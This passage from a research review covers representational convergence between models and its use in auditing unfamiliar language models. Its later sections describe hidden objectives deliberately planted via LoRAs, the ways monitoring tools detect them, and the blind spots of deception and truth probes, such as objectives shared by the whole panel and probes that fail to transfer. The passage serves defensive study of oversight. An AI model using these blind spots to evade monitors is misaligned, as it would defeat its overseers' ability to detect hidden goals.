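Unrelated models score above zero on both measures. With k neighbours and n items, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 picture–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions, so a wider model can get a higher score without being any more similar.

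Depth has a comparable effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for width and depth together, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each picture went with a random caption, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold, τ, that unrelated data should exceed no more than 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

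(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours still differed between models. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours.

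### Disputes over what the models share

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not resemble the item much. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same type of input still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so a larger set doesn't make agreement impossible. The overlap between pictures and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the set. Among recent language models, better results on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with greater similarity to image models.

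Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about whether the shared structure is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. Larger models shared more of these links, even after calibration, so You and colleagues concluded that models converge on relations across the whole set.

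They found much weaker agreement on distances. They tested this by reducing the contribution of each shared neighbour according to how much its distance differed between the two models. In a strict version, a difference of 1% reduced the contribution to 37%, and the score fell to about 6% of its original value. Any test this strict will lower the score, but the score also rose less with model capability, which is better evidence that the models don't converge on distances.

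Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) re-examined all these claims in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also questioned the correction for size. Calibrating the best match across layers changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes, so it shows that the choice of procedure can matter but doesn't establish which trend is right.

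Normalising the vectors differently also reversed a trend in the BLOOMZ family, from 0.70 to −1.00. Because the results are this sensitive to procedure, a rise in CKA is weak evidence of convergence by itself. The critics' results show more consistently that image and language models share distances much less than rough groupings. A generalized helix is a precise geometric arrangement, so the broad statistical evidence gives it little support.

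### Similar representations and different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models that represent a problem alike also reason about it alike. They gave 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across the 91 pairs formed by the 14 smaller models, CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. It fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the pairs.

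Models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Networks of similar design evidently process the same input in similar ways even before training, so a high score can occur without shared knowledge.

The fall in CKA after the decision is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the layers of a transformer have the same width, so width can't explain the fall. But activity may spread over more dimensions in some layers than in others, which also affects CKA.

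Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would be right did so for other models with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% changed on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. These small effects suggest that the shared information matters little, though the probe barely beat guessing and may have missed the information the models use.

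Overall, the models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematical word problems were the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 for the hard ones and 0.89 for the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

This would support the idea of a common number code, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result. The exception also concerns difficulty, not the fall in similarity after the decision. OLMo 2 32B counts against the explanation because it is good at arithmetic, but its number embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern.

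### Language models and brain recordings

Studies that compare language models with brains usually predict one from the other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which fit a linear map from a model's activity to the brain's responses to the same material. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

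Even a perfect model couldn't predict random variation in the recordings, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score the data allow. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) estimates this ceiling from how consistent a participant's responses are when the same story is played several times. When no participant gets the same stimulus twice, researchers can compare participants with one another, as in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025).

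López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. However, one study they review, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained models of the same dimensions. After controlling for dimensions, the study found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested how much of a similarity score depends on the brain data. Rahbar fine-tuned Pythia models of three sizes on 627 sentences with fMRI responses, rewarding the models for arranging the sentences as the brain did. In the smallest model, CKA with the brain data rose from 0.10 to 0.34. The noise ceiling, estimated by comparing one half of the participants with the other, was 0.54.

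Rahbar then trained the same model to match either random noise or shuffled brain data, in which each sentence was paired with the response to another sentence. In both cases, its CKA with the real brain data still reached 0.31. Only about 0.03 of the final score of 0.34 therefore depended on the correct brain responses, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 in the larger models. Without these controls, 0.34 would have looked like well over half of what the data allow.

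The number of dimensions also raised the similarity scores between sets of brain data. Rahbar had reduced the responses to 128 dimensions, and the CKA between the real and shuffled data was 0.20, close to 128/627. This baseline applies to two data sets constructed in the same way, so subtracting it from a model's score would be wrong. The ceiling of 0.54 also comes from comparing two such data sets, so a model's score is hard to interpret as a percentage of the ceiling.

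Training on the real brain data didn't clearly improve the models' grammar. The smallest model chose the grammatical sentence 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, an insignificant difference. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), by contrast, reports that removing brain alignment from a model reduced its linguistic competence. Both results could be right, because removing alignment may also remove information about language that a model needs for other reasons. Rahbar's experiment is also limited because it used one set of recordings and measured similarity on the training sentences.

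### Why the scores can miss a periodic code

Most of these comparisons use captions or sentences, which don't vary systematically by number, so a number code can have little effect on the score. Using numbers themselves instead doesn't fully solve this problem.

Suppose that one model represents the numbers from 0 to 99 on a line, and that another has the same line plus a circle with a period of 10. Let the variance along each of the circle's two directions be a fraction f of the variance along the line. The line and the circle are almost uncorrelated over this range, so

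CKA ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2f²)

| f | CKA | Overlap of the two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

CKA hardly falls when only one of the two models has a periodic code, because the directions with the most variance dominate the score. In an analysis of images and captions by Koepke and colleagues, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive to the periodic code, but only when the circle is large enough. With f = 0.1, the nearest neighbours of 47 are 46 and 48 in both models, but with f = 0.2 they are 37 and 57 in the model with the circle.

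Shuffling doesn't rule out this mistake, because two plain number lines would also score far above the shuffled level. The similarity that Štefánik and colleagues found between number embeddings has the same limitation.

Two models can also share a periodic code and still have a low score. If both have the same period-10 circle with f = 0.2, but their largest components are equally strong and unrelated, CKA is only 0.07. Two circles with periods of 10 and 20 have a CKA of zero over the numbers from 0 to 99. Grid modules with different spacings would score close to zero for the same reason, even if each had a perfect hexagonal lattice.

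Comparing grid cells with a language model is also difficult because both measures require the two systems to respond to matching items. Researchers could pair each number with a position on a track, but they would have to choose arbitrarily how many centimetres correspond to an increase of one, and the score would depend on that choice. They could instead identify the cycles in each system separately and then compare their structure, as Gardner and colleagues did when they looked for a torus in each grid module.

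## Tests of shared representations for auditing unfamiliar models

An auditor can record all of a new language model's activity but has no labels for it. Researchers have already found, tested and labeled features in older models, but the auditor can reuse that work only if five conditions hold. A feature from an older model must also exist in the new one, and the auditor must be able to locate it even though the new model's activations have different axes and often a different number of dimensions. The feature must mean the same thing in the new model and influence what that model does. The auditor must also be able to tell if any of these conditions fails.

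The last requirement is easy to overlook, because a tool developed on another model gives a reading whether or not it works on the new one. A deception probe may find nothing because the model is honest, or because the model is dishonest and the probe doesn't fit it.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Most catalogues of features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activity by adding a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. If such a dictionary listed the model's true features, retraining it should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries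 for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule looser than in Paulo and Belrose's work. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features still covered much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the dictionaries were dividing up the same region of activity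 differently.

For example, suppose one dictionary covers the plane of a period-10 circle with three directions 120 degrees apart, and the three directions from another run lie halfway between them. Each direction is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the dictionaries share none of these features, even though they cover the same plane. An auditor looking for a number code should therefore compare planes rather than single features.

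### A reference atlas of five models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on several models together, so that researchers could label it once. They used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To simulate encountering an unfamiliar model, they trained the dictionary on a panel of four models and then attached the fifth. They did this twice, leaving Mistral out of one atlas and Qwen out of the other.

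An encoder converts the panel models' activity on a piece of text into a single list, z, of 65,536 feature activations, most of them zero. Each panel model has its own matrix, which turns z back into that model's activity. To attach a new model, Wu and Che run it and the panel on the same text, keep z fixed, and fit a matrix D so that Dz comes as close as possible to the new model's activity, h. Column j of D is then the new model's direction for feature j, which already has a label.

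The encoder never receives the new model's activity. An active feature shows that the panel models responded to something in the text, and D shows how the new model's activity tends to change at the same time. This correlation between models helps to locate a feature, but it doesn't show that the new model uses the feature.

Wu and Che measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = ‖h − Dz‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

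where h̄ is the model's average activity. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than the average. They also put the reconstruction into the model and measured how far its next-word predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

| Model | FVU as a panel member | FVU when left out | KL divergence when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
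| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.25 |

The KL divergence for panel members ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, so Mistral's predictions were preserved about as well as those of the worst panel member. Qwen's predictions were disturbed about seven times as much when it was left out as when it belonged to the panel. Wu and Che interpret this gap as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside what the other four models share. This interpretation is only partly convincing because the encoder receives a panel member's activity directly, so any model should do worse when left out. By FVU, Mistral lost slightly more than Qwen.

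The labelled features did influence the new models in one test. Wu and Che found the features that distinguished refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and added as many as ten of the corresponding directions to each new model's activity. Out of 100 harmful requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 28 to 58 and Qwen's from 74 to 98. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### Planted objectives in the unexplained part

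Wu and Che also gave both models hidden objectives, using small additions to their weights called LoRAs. One made the model promote a fictional dessert brand, another argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and a third advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che attached each altered model to the atlas using neutral text. Then they subtracted the reconstruction, trained a second, smaller dictionary on what remained, and ranked its features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts.

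A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. The objective was easy to find because the shared features had failed to reconstruct it. Ordinary vocabulary and stock phrases of AI assistants were mostly gone from the remainder, which left more room for the objective in the second dictionary. In Mistral, the best objective-related feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary single-model dictionary and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and Llama.

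This use of universality only requires models to share enough ordinary features for unusual ones to stand out, which is less demanding than cataloguing every feature. But an objective shared by all the panel models would also look ordinary, so auditors using the atlas would miss it.

The ranking also relied on transcripts that already showed the objective, so anyone who had them could discover the dessert brand by reading them. Wu and Che did not test whether the method works on text chosen without knowing what to look for, which a real auditor would need. Their objectives were small, easy to recognise from their wording, and absent from the panel by design. A goal that develops during ordinary training might be spread across features the models share.

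The comparison with other dictionaries covers only Mistral, and it may favour the atlas. The second dictionary was trained on a small set of transcripts, many of which expressed the objective, while the other dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens. Concentrated training data could raise the objective's rank even without the atlas. Training an ordinary dictionary on the same transcripts would show whether the atlas or the training data explains the ranking.

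Wu and Che then pushed each model's activity away from the six directions most associated with the objective. At full strength, this intervention reduced the share of test answers that expressed the objective from 100% to zero. The control answers never expressed it, with or without the intervention, so we can't tell from them whether the intervention did other damage. Wu and Che accept that it may just make answers generic, and they recommend it for diagnosis rather than repair.

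In the unaltered Qwen model, the unexplained part contained features for emergency powers, media suspension and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. This suggests that the features influence Qwen's answers, but each set had only 20 prompts and the scores came from an automated rubric. Whether the features count as unexplained also depends on the panel, because adding a model trained on similar material could move them into the shared dictionary without any change to Qwen.

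### Dictionaries and interfaces for single models

An auditor can use the atlas only while the whole panel is running. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by giving each model its own encoder into a common dictionary. During training, they selected the active features using all the models together half of the time and one model alone the other half. The dictionary covered four base models with about a billion parameters each. When each model was used alone, the dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in its activity, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries.

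Ognev and colleagues attach a new model by freezing the dictionary and training only that model's encoder and decoder. When they left out each of the four models in turn and attached it this way, it reached about 98% of the explained variance of its own dictionary. Hunyuan 1.8B, from a company with no model in the original four, slightly exceeded the explained variance of its own dictionary. When they imitated Wu and Che's method by fitting only a decoder, the left-out Gemma model reached 80%, but they tested this on their own dictionary, not on the original atlas.

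The features' labels transferred between models better than their effects on output did. A label that described a feature clearly in at least one model usually described it well in the others, although only about a sixth of the features had such a label. Ognev and colleagues also scored how well each feature could steer a model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. A label such as "cardinal numbers" may therefore be right in a new model even if the feature does something different there. Because the training rewarded the models for using the same features, the agreement shows that a common dictionary is possible, but not that the models would have developed one independently.

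Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected models through a shared space without requiring its features to be sparse. Before training, they checked whether a simple linear map could match each candidate's activity to that of Llama 3.2 3B on the same text. For four candidates, the map picked out the right text from 4,096 possibilities at least 98% of the time. It succeeded less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so they left those models out. Wu and Che did attach a Mistral model to their atlas, so incompatibility may depend on the method as well as the model. Still, the check needs no labels, and an auditor could use it to find out early that a tool won't fit a model.

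Passing the check doesn't guarantee that every tool will work. Kim and colleagues translated OLMo 2's activity into the space of Qwen 2.5, where an existing tool describes activity in words. A classifier could identify eight kinds of text from the descriptions with 86% to 100% recall, but recall for positive or negative sentiment was 6%. A probe applied directly in the shared space could still detect sentiment from OLMo's activity, so the information had been lost either in the translation to Qwen's space or in the description. The researchers could see the failure because they knew the right answers, which an auditor with unlabelled text would not have.

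### Moving a probe between models

Linear probes are simpler to reuse than dictionaries. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran the same 600 unlabelled sentences through two models, found the rotation that best aligned their activity, and applied it to a probe trained on the first model. They tested six models from four families. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided the rotation by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts. If the reference texts relate to one another similarly in both models, the same probe can work on both.

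Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The first set of scores below comes from probes trained on the tested model itself.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Own probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpman and Altun | Whether a prompt is unsafe | 0.98 | 0.97 |
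| Alpman and Altun | Whether a statement is true | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Alpman and Altun | Whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Whether the model's maths solution will be correct, four similar models | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Bakker and Louizos | The same, for GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Properties of the prompt transferred better than predictions of what the model would do. This fits Usama and Chang's finding that models become less similar once their success is predictable. For agreement with the user, about two thirds of the loss came from the direction itself transferring poorly, and the rest from the models giving in on different prompts. A logistic regression probe did worse, falling from 0.82 to 0.62. Kim and colleagues report a perfect score for a transferred sycophancy probe, but it only had to distinguish prompts that ask "are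 you sure?" from ordinary ones, so the score doesn't show that it detects sycophancy.

An auditor could miss the transfer failure on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model can predict from its activity whether its solution will be correct, but the transferred probe performed almost at chance. Probes for trivia questions had transferred to the same model very well, which would have wrongly suggested that this probe would transfer too. Without labelled examples from GPT-OSS-20B, the auditor would have had the probe's scores but could not have measured their accuracy.

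Alpman and Altun also found that a mapping that matches two models better overall can transfer probes less well. Ordinary regression predicted one model's activity from the other's more accurately than the rotation did, but probes transferred by regression performed worse on all four main tasks. Regression reduces its error most by fitting the strongest directions, and it shrinks the weak ones. The property being probed may lie in a weak direction, as a small number code might. A rotation preserves lengths within the subspace it maps, so it does not shrink weak directions there.

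A successful transfer doesn't mean the models use the same direction either. For one task based on maths problems, the transferred probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the model's own probe but kept about 95% of that probe's advantage over chance. When many directions carry a property, a probe can succeed without identifying the one the model uses.

### An audit for periods 2, 5 and 10

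Number codes are a good test case because the auditor always knows the right answer. For example, an auditor might want to know whether an unknown model's number code has the usual periods of 2, 5 and 10.

The test depends on the tokenizer. If each number from 0 to 999 has its own token, the auditor can compute a spectrum from their embeddings. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 complete exactly 500, 200 and 100 cycles over this list, so each falls on a single frequency. Repeating the analysis with only the numbers from 0 to 499 helps rule out waves that appear just because nearby numbers have similar embeddings.

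If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the ten digit embeddings cover only one cycle of a period-10 code, which is too little to establish it. The auditor then has to use the residual stream, where a position after the number, such as the equals sign after a sum, gives a more informative test than the number's last digit. The final token of 47 is "7", so a probe there could get all three residues just by recognising the token. Tokenizers that use three-digit blocks have the same problem, because 1,000 is a multiple of 10 and the last block alone determines the residue.

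Next, the auditor trains linear probes to read the residues and tests them on numbers left out of training. The numbers should appear in ordinary text as well as in sums, since probes trained only on sums may fail elsewhere. Middle layers are the best place to start, because Štefánik and colleagues found that they represent a number in a small set of features, while the first and last layers spread it across many. If the auditor doesn't know which numeral base the model's training data used, they can use another probe from the same work, which learns the frequency of each wave instead of assuming it.

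A pass means the spikes are present and the probes can read the residues. A pass would be unsurprising in a model trained on decimal text, since Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect probes for these periods in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. After a pass, the auditor could read a number's last digit from the model's activity and try interventions that worked on other models. A pass would not show that the model uses the code to calculate.

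To test that, the auditor could give the model "47 + 5" and change the phases for 47 to those for 48. The period-2 hand moves from 180 to 0 degrees, the period-5 hand from 144 to 216, and the period-10 hand from 252 to 288. All three must move, because otherwise the circles would encode inconsistent last digits and a failure would be hard to interpret. If the answer changes from 52 to 53, the model uses at least part of the code for this sum. The auditor would have to repeat the test with other numbers and operations before relying on the code more widely.

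An auditor who finds spikes but no readable residues can conclude much less. How often different numbers appear in the training text is enough to produce the spikes, so they mainly suggest that the model learned from ordinary decimal text. They don't let the auditor read a digit or give any reason to expect an intervention to work. The model may still form a readable code after the embedding, so the auditor should test later layers before concluding that it has none.

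An auditor might fail to find spikes or readable residues for several reasons. Missing spikes would be so unusual in a model trained on decimal text that the auditor should first check for a mistake, such as putting the tokens in the wrong order. If the model learned arithmetic in base 15, the periods to look for are 3, 5 and 15. If it learned in base 16, or learned only sums in which every number is a single token, the training experiments give little reason to expect readable residues. A failure also doesn't mean that the model is bad at arithmetic; OLMo 2 32B is a counterexample.

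### From number to honesty

Universality is a useful prior for numbers. An auditor can use it to choose which periods to test before interpreting the new model. The test takes little compute, and failures can be detected because the correct answers are known. The symmetry of addition and the repeating digits of decimal text are also reasons to expect periodic codes, and an auditor can check whether the new model's training data and tokenizer favour them.

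No known symmetry of this kind applies to goals, honesty or deception. Negation may come closest, because negating a statement twice restores its original meaning. A model might therefore have a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite signs. The symmetry doesn't determine whether that direction represents truth, the presence of the word "not" or agreement with the user's beliefs, because negation reverses all three.

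This ambiguity matters in practice for truth probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Those trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. A probe trained on another type, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, meaning it usually ranked false examples above true ones. Truth and sycophancy were also less closely aligned in chat models than in their base models. Further training can therefore make a probe less valid even within one family of models.

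Other evidence better supports a shared code for deception. *Rift* (2026) found that a deception probe trained on one family of models could detect deception in another. But the transfer was more fragile when the honest and deceptive prompts had the same length, which suggests that the probe relied partly on length.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how a probe can learn the wrong property without any sign of it in training. If every training example comes from a setting in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe for one is also a perfect probe for the other. In a setting that rewards deception, the two answers differ. A probe that had learned the expected answer would then label the lie as true, both in the original model and in any model it transferred to. An auditor can't detect this mistake by checking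 that models agree, because they may all represent the expected answer in the same way. The auditor needs examples from the new model in which the truth and the expected answer differ.
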